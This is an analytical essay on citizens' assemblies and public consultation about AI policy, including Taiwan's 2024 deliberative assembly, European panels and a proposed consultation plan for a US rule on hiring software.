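The best-known assembly on AI policy took place online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. Taiwan's government wanted to know how large internet platforms should use AI against false information, including deepfakes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, a rate of under 1 percent. The 447 participants met in 44 small groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital industries. They read a handbook, discussed four questions and put their own questions to eight experts.

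The ministry's figures don't support a later claim by Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, that the participants had the same mix of education and occupation as the population. The ministry matched people by sex, age and region. Only 12 percent of the participants had no education beyond high school, and about 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 percent of Taiwanese employees.

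Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and most of their views barely moved:

| Share who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92% | 90% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 90% | 86% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed them | 90% | 84% |
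| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83% | 56% |

An ordinary survey would have given the ministry nearly the same answer on the first three. The discussion changed people's answers substantially only on algorithms, perhaps because they heard about the drawbacks of disclosure. They may also have responded to how the handbook or the experts presented disclosure. The ministry compared the same people before and after the discussion, so its figures can't separate the two explanations.

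Tang claims much more for the assembly, saying that its ideas became law only two months later and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025. The published dates show a somewhat slower process. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The main act took effect on 31 July, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024), and officials were still writing some of the detailed regulations that autumn.

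The bill required advertisers to disclose deepfakes, which participants had supported. But in its own report, the ministry says only that the results "correspond to" the draft, and the assembly's four questions were about information in general, not fraudulent advertising. Officials may well have wanted the law already, though the assembly could still have helped them by showing that tough rules for platforms were popular. If the scams fell by as much as Tang says, the law and the people who enforced it deserve most of the credit.

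### Assemblies that governments could ignore

Taiwan's ministry ran its own assembly while the cabinet was preparing a bill. Most of the European examples were less closely tied to a decision.

The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Two members of parliament spoke on the first day, but no public authority had promised to reply to the proposals. The EPFL AI Center describes them as a basis for further reflection.

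Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, sets out nine messages. The message on work is that AI should help people without replacing them, which is general enough to fit almost any policy. The panel also came too late to influence the main terms of the AI Act, which EU negotiators had settled in December 2023.

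In Britain, the research company Ipsos held a public dialogue for the government on the AI skills people will need. The research ended in March 2025 (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026, *AI Skills for Life and Work*), and the government published it ten months later with a statement that the findings did not represent its views or policy. Participants had no way to tell whether anyone had used what they said.

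Some governments have not yet held a citizens' assembly on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in a list of 85 recommendations, described in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee asked again in June 2026, and its vice-chair was still urging the government to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a meeting of professionals and organisations in Britain has called for a permanent assembly.

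California is combining an open call with discussions among a smaller group. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) invited anyone to sign up online and describe how AI affects their work. A smaller group that reflects the state's workforce was then to discuss the ideas in live forums from late summer. This could work well if the forum participants judge the ideas gathered online. However, if the state picks the smaller group from those who signed up, it will miss everyone who never heard of the website, even if the group matches the workforce by job and region.

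The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* promises that this is "not just another comment box that disappears into the void". No one can judge that promise until the state shows which decisions the answers changed.

### Which recommendations has anyone tried?

Aaronson and Moreno end their comparison of the United States, Australia and Colombia with seven recommendations. They did not test them, but other evidence bears on most of them:

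| Recommendation | Closest trial |
|---|---|
| Teach people about AI and give them clear background material | Taiwan's participants scored slightly better on a quiz afterwards (4.0 correct answers, up from 3.5) |
| Keep comment websites open, with a contact person who replies | None of the three governments tested whether this changes who comments |
| Advertise widely, with help from celebrities and other trusted people | Musicians helped Britain's copyright campaign, which mostly reached people with a stake in the result |
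| Hold regular online town halls | Australia held one, but published no details of who attended |
| Try contests, crowdsourcing and similar methods | In a US experiment, over 80 percent of participants felt "more heard" using an AI discussion tool than in a chat room |
| Include people who are poor, marginalised or offline | Door-to-door recruitment for EU panels |
| Respond to what people say | Australia's interim response |

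The Carnegie Mellon University experiment with the discussion tool involved two groups of 75 people. It measured how they felt after half an hour, and no government decision depended on what they said. If a government used the tool, people could feel heard even if it ignored their views.

Including people also takes more than recruiting a more varied group. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a policy brief that urges the EU to plan its assemblies around people who face several disadvantages at once. For the hiring rule, that might mean planning for an older applicant who has a disability and needs an interpreter.

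### Cost, delay and control

Assemblies cost far more per person than a comment website because organisers must recruit and pay participants, train facilitators and rent a venue. A government can't justify that expense for every rule. An assembly makes most sense when officials must choose between competing values and have not yet decided.

Delay is a particular problem for US agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more people, and approval often takes six months or more. A request for information in the Federal Register is exempt. The law was meant to protect people from pointless forms, but it makes it easier for an agency to hear from people who choose to respond than to survey a random sample.

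The organisers of an assembly also have a lot of control over the result. In Taiwan, three of the four questions were about how platforms should use AI, which left little room to say that they shouldn't. In Switzerland, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introduction to AI, and one of the final proposals was steady funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Participants may have wanted the funding anyway, and they rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice which arguments an organiser has left out. Critics of the EU's technology panels use "citizenwashing" to describe exercises whose design leads people to what officials and industry already wanted.

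A government is usually free to ignore an assembly. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 percent of people thought their government was likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation. A US agency can't promise to adopt an assembly's recommendations, because it has to keep an open mind until it has considered the comments. But the assembly could file its report as a comment, and the agency would then have to answer any significant argument in it.

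### A plan for the hiring rule

Suppose the Department of Labor wants to consult properly on its rule on testing hiring software. It first publishes a list of the groups it needs to hear from: vendors, large and small employers, recruiters, unions, civil rights groups and rejected applicants, especially older and disabled ones. In the same month, it applies for approval to run interviews and a survey.

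| Month | Who | What the Department asks | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Vendors, employers, researchers | Rejection rates by group, test methods and costs | RFI with a short list of questions for each |
| 9–12 | 120 rejected applicants | What happened, and what the employer told them | Paid interviews |
| 9–12 | 2,000 adults | Whether software may reject someone before a person looks | Random-sample survey |
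| 13–14 | 60 adults | When a person should have to look, given the cost | Citizens' assembly over two weekends |
| 18–21 | Anyone | Whether the proposed rule would work | Open comment period, with free help for people who want to write |

Most of this would fit into the years that staff usually spend drafting a major rule anyway.

Many applicants don't know that software rejected them, but the employers do. The Department could ask employers to forward an invitation to a random selection of the applicants their software rejected. Employers with something to hide might refuse, so the Department should publish how many refused and recruit other applicants through job centres. With 120 people drawn at random, it would have a 70 percent chance of meeting at least one person with a problem that affects 1 percent of rejected applicants, although one case would not show how common the problem was.

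For the assembly, 10,000 letters would produce about 250 volunteers at the Swiss response rate. At Taiwan's lower rate, they would produce fewer than 90, barely enough to choose a balanced group of 60. A vendor, a union and a disability group should check the briefing material before the assembly meets, and the members should be able to call a witness of their own.

The Department can use one source to follow up another, but it shouldn't add their answers together, because they address different questions. Suppose several blind applicants say in interviews that the online form timed out before their screen readers had finished. The interviews can't show how often this happens, so the Department asks vendors for their records and finds that it is common. The test had missed these applicants because it counted only completed applications.

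On the question of values, suppose 70 percent of people in the survey want a person to review every rejection, but the assembly, after hearing what this would cost, recommends a review only when an applicant asks for one. The Department might reasonably prefer the assembly's answer because its members considered the cost, but it should publish both results and explain its choice. It also has to stay within the powers Congress gave it, whatever the assembly recommends.

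With the final rule, the Department publishes a table of what people asked for and what it did. A few of the rows might look like this:

| Who asked | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | Exempt small firms from the test | Partly accepted: small firms may pool their results | Forty applicants are too few for a reliable test |
| Blind applicants | Count people whose applications timed out | Accepted | Vendors' records confirmed the problem |
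| Assembly, 47 of 60 members | Human review on request within 10 days | Partly accepted: 20 days | Small employers have too few staff |
| 70 percent of people surveyed | Human review of every rejection | Rejected | High cost, and the assembly preferred review on request |

A panel's rejected requests are as important as its accepted ones. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* lists examples of how the Commission's 2025 budget proposal reflects the recommendations of a panel of 150 citizens. The Commission published the proposal about two months after the panel finished, so it had probably planned some of those measures already, but readers can't tell which ones from a list of matches alone.

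The Department can make its claims easier to check by publishing the position it held before each stage and showing the proposed and final text side by side. It should also identify changes that came from private meetings or White House review. A year after the rule takes effect, it could interview some of the same applicants again and ask whether anyone reviewed their applications when they asked.
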